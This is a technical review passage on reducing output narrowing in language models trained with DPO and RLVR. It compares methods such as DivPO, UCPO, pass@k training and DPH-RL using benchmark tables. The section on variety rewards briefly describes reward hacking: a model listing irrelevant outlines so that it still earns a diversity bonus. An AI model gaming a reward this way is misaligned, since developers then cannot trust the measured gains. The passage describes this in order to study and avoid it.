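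Maniparambil and colleagues found larger gains on an untrained task when they improved competition mathematics by training on logic puzzles. Trying a hypothesis and checking it helps with both puzzles and mathematics. By contrast, switching from code to ordinary language hurt the Qwen models' performance on Minerva. So whether training on one skill helps another may depend on whether the method it reinforces suits the new task.

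A faulty checker can make the damage much worse. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker made errors that depended partly on the format of the answer. After RLVR without correction for these errors, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. This drop would not have appeared in the training checker's scores, because the checker scored none of those questions.

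## Choosing pairs and objectives that keep outputs varied

A developer can counter narrowing by changing the pairs, the training objective, or the schedule (which problems to train on and for how long). Changing the pairs is the easiest because the training code stays the same. Researchers designed most of the new objectives for RLVR, though several have a counterpart for preference pairs.

### Choosing the rare good answer

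When responses have scores, the usual DPO recipe pairs the best with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed this rule and left the DPO loss alone. Their method, DivPO, builds one pair per prompt:

1. Sample several responses from the model and score them.
2. Put the responses with scores near the top into a good pool and those near the bottom into a poor pool. A setting ρ fixes how near, as a share of the range. If scores run from 2 to 10 and ρ is 0.25, the good pool starts at 8 and the poor pool ends at 4.
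3. Choose the rarest response in the good pool and reject the commonest one in the poor pool.

Rarity can be measured by how improbable a response is under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by asking a language model to pick the most unusual response. The probability of a whole text falls with its length, so the first measure would favour long responses unless it is corrected for length.

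In their main test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and give them in a fixed format. A rule-based check accepted any output in the right format as valid. They drew 10,000 outputs from each trained model and counted the different names, cities and occupations, each as a share of the valid outputs. The table shows the average of the three shares, and its DivPO results are for the word-frequency version.

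| Training | Different values, % | Valid outputs, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4 | 99.3 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0 | 98.7 |
| DPO, new pairs at every step | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| DivPO, new pairs at every step | 54.1 | 99.8 |

DivPO's outputs were only slightly lower in quality than DPO's. A separate reward model gave them an average score of 0.139 to 0.141, against 0.139 to 0.142 for DPO. The "45.6% more diverse" in the paper's abstract matches the gap in percentage points between the last two rows, but the higher figure is more than six times the lower. The untrained model's 24.1% isn't comparable with the rest, because it comes from fewer than half as many valid outputs and repeats become more common as the number of outputs grows.

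In the two DPO rows, training on fresh pairs with a pass-or-fail format check left less than half as much variety as training on fixed pairs with the same check. We would expect this if narrowing compounds once the model's own outputs become its next training data.

Because every valid person scored the same, both pools contained all the valid outputs, and the rejected response was a common valid one. This is harmless with invented people, but in mathematics it would train the model against a correct solution, so a developer with a correctness checker should take the rejected answer only from the failing outputs. Picking the rarest passing output is also risky in mathematics, because it may be a lucky guess reached through strange reasoning.

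Lanchantin and colleagues also report 74.6% more variety in stories at similar win rates, and 46.2% more on general instructions with a win rate 2.4% higher than DPO's. But a later paper, *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026), applied DivPO to three models that had already been through post-training, and the number of distinct answers changed by only 0%, −6% and −4%. It used *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 prompts to which people would give varied answers. The *NoveltyBench* paper found that all twenty leading models it tested lacked variety, and that larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones of the same family.

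Their own method, REDIPO, raised the number of distinct answers by 134%, 33% and 44%. It samples from the base model as well as the post-trained one, has the post-trained model rewrite the base model's responses, and filters them for safety and instruction-following. The preferred response in each pair is the one that adds the most variety among those of similar quality. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up. Samuel and colleagues had an interest in DivPO doing badly, but their DivPO result is plausible, because a selection rule can only pick from what the model samples. If post-training has already removed most alternatives, the samples may not include a response that is both rare and good.

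### Rebalancing the eight answers

A developer can keep all the passing answers and give the unusual ones more weight, instead of picking a single rare answer. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) scores each preferred response by its average embedding distance from the other preferred responses to the same prompt, and builds such scores into the training objective. Its models produced more novel and varied writing than GPT-4o in human and automatic evaluations.

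In the odd-number problem, suppose the distance between two solutions is 0 if they use the same method and 1 if they use different methods. Each A answer then scores 0.5 and the B answer scores 1. If we weight each pair by its chosen answer's score, A's ten pairs and B's five pairs each total 5. With two methods, the totals always match, whatever the counts. But real embeddings may put A and B close together, so it is safer to label the methods and balance the numbers directly.

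The table shows several ways to do this, with three failing answers that attempted A and two that attempted B, as before.

| Pairing rule | Pairs | A chosen / rejected | B chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass with every failure | 15 | 10 / 9 | 5 / 6 |
| Each failure once with A and once with B | 10 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 4 |
| The same, leaving out one failed A attempt | 8 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Only pairs that use the same method | 8 | 6 / 6 | 2 / 2 |
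| Rarest pass with commonest kind of failure | 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

Balancing only the chosen side reverses the tilt, because A is now rejected more often than it is chosen. Leaving out one failed A attempt balances both sides. Pairing within a method also balances both sides and directs the training signal at the mistake, but the paired answers can be very similar, and DPO is then most likely to make both less probable. The last row follows the DivPO idea and never chooses A. This might be useful over several rounds, since A would become the rare method and then be chosen, but in a single round it could replace one dominant method with another.

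In the simplified model of DPO from earlier, equal numbers of pairs keep A and B at their old ratio of 2 to 1. To make them equally common, a developer would have to give B more pairs than A. This follows from the model's arithmetic and has not been tested, and it can help only on prompts where both methods appear among the passing answers. Eight samples include a B answer 66% of the time and sixteen include one 88% of the time, so drawing more samples also helps. How much single-attempt accuracy would fall is unknown. The drop should be small if both methods are about equally reliable, and larger if B often fails.

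### Rewarding an even spread among correct answers

The closest equivalent for RLVR is Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), by Lochab and colleagues. For each problem it maximises

$$\log Z(x) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(u \,\|\, q\big),$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of a correct answer, $q$ is its distribution over the correct answers, and $u$ gives each of them the same share. The setting $\tau$ controls the strength of the penalty for an uneven spread. In a group with $n$ passing answers, the algorithm calculates the share $\hat q_i$ that each one has of their combined probability, and turns it into a weight:

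$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}.$$

It then multiplies the answer's usual GRPO score by $n w_i$. The weights add up to one, so this changes how the reward is divided among correct answers but not the total. In the eight-answer example, GRPO gives each passing answer 1.29. If the B answer is half as likely as each A answer and $\tau = 0.5$, each A answer gets 1.13 and the B answer gets 1.61.

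They argue that an even spread is safest. If a new kind of problem rules out one of two methods and nobody knows which, a model that splits its answers evenly between them keeps half of its successes in the worst case, while one with a 2-to-1 split keeps a third. This treats all correct answers as equally good, although one may be much clearer than another. In practice, the formula also works on individual texts rather than methods, and two long solutions by the same method can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude. Taken literally, it could give nearly all of the $\tau$ share to the least likely text, which is often the longest.

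Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 competition problems. The table shows average pass@1 / pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. Variety is the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that don't occur in the other correct solutions to the same problem.

| Training | DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B | DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
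| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 | 0.182 |
| GRPO with an entropy term | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 0.154 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 0.187 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 0.215 |

UCPO lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2 points on the smallest model and hardly at all on the other two. Variety among correct answers was 45% higher than with GRPO on AIME and 13% higher on MATH. The largest gain in pass@64, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, is four problems out of 30. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it shows that UCPO narrows outputs less than GRPO does, not that it prevents narrowing. All the evidence is from mathematics. The same weights could be applied to DPO by multiplying each pair's loss by the weight of its chosen answer, but Lochab and colleagues tested only RLVR.

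The entropy term rewards uncertainty about every token, in wrong answers as well as correct ones. That may be why the correct answers varied less with the term than without it.

### Training for pass@k

Another approach is to reward the model for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with success rate $p$, the derivative given earlier is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=8$, it is 3.8 at a success rate of 10% and 0.06 at 50%, whereas for pass@1 it is always 1. The training effort therefore shifts from problems the model often solves to those it rarely solves.

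The table above includes one such method, pass@k training, which Zhipeng Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its pass@1 was 4.7 to 6.7 points lower than GRPO's, and its pass@64 was 0.2 to 3.1 points higher. UCPO did better on both measures with all three models. Pass@k training also hardly changed the variety of correct answers, which makes sense because pass@k depends only on $p$.

A developer using preference pairs can imitate the shift by taking more pairs from prompts with few passing answers, but the checker's false positives are most harmful on those prompts.

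### Rehearsing what the model could already do

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, try to keep the original model's abilities by having the new model practise them. Their method, DPH-RL, splits the training problems before RLVR starts:

1. Sample eight answers to each problem from the original model.
2. Set aside the problems that it nearly always solves, for example in at least six attempts out of eight, and store correct answers to them.
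3. On the remaining problems, train with the ordinary reward and no KL penalty.
4. On the problems set aside, drop the reward and penalise the model for making the stored answers less likely.

When the penalty is the forward KL divergence, the last step amounts to SFT on the original model's correct answers. Unlike the usual reverse KL penalty, this penalty can keep reinforcing an answer that the current model no longer samples. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which treats the two models more symmetrically.

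This is one of the few remedies with results outside mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for BIRD, then tested it on BIRD, on Spider (a second set of database questions), and on six mathematics benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts.

| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
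| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |
| DPH-RL, JS on all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 | – |

Rehearsal did not reduce single-answer accuracy here. It prevented nearly all of the loss in mathematics but only part of the loss on database queries, where pass@16 stayed below the untrained model's in both standard versions. Applying the penalty to every problem raised pass@16 on BIRD above the untrained model's, but the single-answer score fell below GRPO's.

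The same idea could be applied when building preference pairs, with almost no extra work. Adding an SFT loss during DPO, on stored answers to the prompts where every answer passed, would be close to the forward-KL version of DPH-RL, though the DPH-RL experiments did not cover DPO. Keeping all the passing answers to each prompt, not just one, would preserve more of the rarer methods.

### Changing the schedule

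Stopping training early and skipping problems that the model already solves don't require a new objective. Yuan and colleagues compared both with a full run of 20 epochs, using a version of RLVR that gives correct outputs less weight than wrong ones. The table shows averages across OlympiadBench and Minerva, the two benchmarks where narrowing was clearest.

| Schedule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1, % | Pass@256, % |
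|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| 20 epochs | 38.7 | 75.8 |
| Stop after 10 epochs | 37.5 | 76.6 |
| Stop after 5 epochs | 36.2 | 78.4 |
| 20 epochs, skipping problems with 8 of 8 correct | 34.6 | 78.9 |
| 20 epochs, skipping problems with 6 or more of 8 correct | 36.5 | 79.0 |

Stopping after 5 epochs or skipping solved problems recovers most of the lost pass@256 but lowers pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. Stopping after 10 epochs lowers pass@1 by only about 1 point but recovers only a fifth of the lost pass@256. Yuan and colleagues write that skipping problems with six or more successes out of eight preserves nearly all of pass@1, but on Minerva pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 35.0%. Problems with eight successes already have no effect in GRPO or pair building. A developer using pairs would therefore have to drop problems with six or seven successes as well, and would lose some pairs the model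 could still learn from.

These results come from one model trained on mathematics. For any task, it makes sense to stop training when accuracy on a held-out checker levels off, because this also saves compute. Mixing in the parameters of an earlier checkpoint recovered a little coverage on Countdown without lowering pass@1, and a second SFT stage on broader data restored some variety in Olmo 3. Both methods work with DPO as easily as with RLVR.

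### When variety becomes a target

A model can learn to exploit a reward for variety, as it can other rewards. In *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline up to five possible solutions, select one and work it out. During RLVR, responses with a correct final answer earned a bonus for outlines with dissimilar embeddings. The bonus grew gradually, to a maximum weight of 0.5, so that the models would first learn to be accurate.

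Removing the bonus lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's success rate within three attempts from 64.8% to 60.2% on OlympiadBench, and from 69.9% to 66.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Cao and colleagues don't report single-attempt accuracy. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 made training unstable and gave worse results than 0.5. The outlines could become alike if the weight was too low, and the model produced dissimilar outlines at the expense of correct answers when it was too high.

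Giving the bonus only to correct answers does not fully prevent this. A model could list four irrelevant outlines, use its usual method and still get the full bonus. GRPO can also magnify small differences. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their correctness rewards cancel out and only the bonuses affect the scores, which GRPO divides by their standard deviation. A difference of 0.02 in the bonus can then count as much as the difference between right and wrong in another group.

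*Creative Priming* (2026) describes a baseline for open-ended writing that multiplies quality by variety instead of adding them, so a response with zero quality gets no reward, however unusual it is. But a response with a quality of 0.5 and a variety of 0.8 gets the same reward as one with a quality of 0.8 and a variety of 0.5.

The checker can also understate a varied model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues point out that such a model may present its answers in more varied forms, which a strict format check marks as wrong, so they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response. A developer who sees accuracy fall after adding a remedy should read some of the new failures to see whether the answers are wrong or only formatted differently.

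Raising the sampling temperature instead of retraining recovered very little in the Countdown and mathematics experiments. A higher temperature makes rare methods more likely, but it also makes rare errors more likely. Suppose the model starts with method B's first token one time in a thousand. A temperature of 1.5 raises this to about one in a hundred. If each of the next 200 tokens also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a harmful error, the same change lowers the chance of a solution without such errors from 82% to 14%.

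### Choosing by use

When a developer needs only one reliable answer, variety among correct solutions matters little, and plain DPO or GRPO is a reasonable choice. The developer should pick the checkpoint by accuracy on a held-out checker. If the model also has to keep other skills, rehearsal on the problems it already solved is worth adding, since it did not reduce accuracy in the database experiments.

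When users can make many attempts and have a checker, the first steps are to sample 16 answers per prompt, balance the pairs by method and leave out prompts that the model nearly always solves. With RLVR, current evidence favours starting with UCPO over pass@k training. The main measure to track is pass@k, with $k$ set to the number of attempts users will actually make, alongside pass@1, because a gain in pass@k does not justify a 3-point loss in pass@1 if most users make only one attempt.

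For open-ended writing, a correctness check can enforce a format or length but can't measure whether a story is good. A DivPO-style rule with a quality threshold is easy to try if the model's own samples still differ. If they have already become alike, rewriting the base model's responses, as REDIPO does, is better supported by evidence. The test should count distinct responses to the same prompt, and people should read a sample of them, since an unusual response may just be bad.
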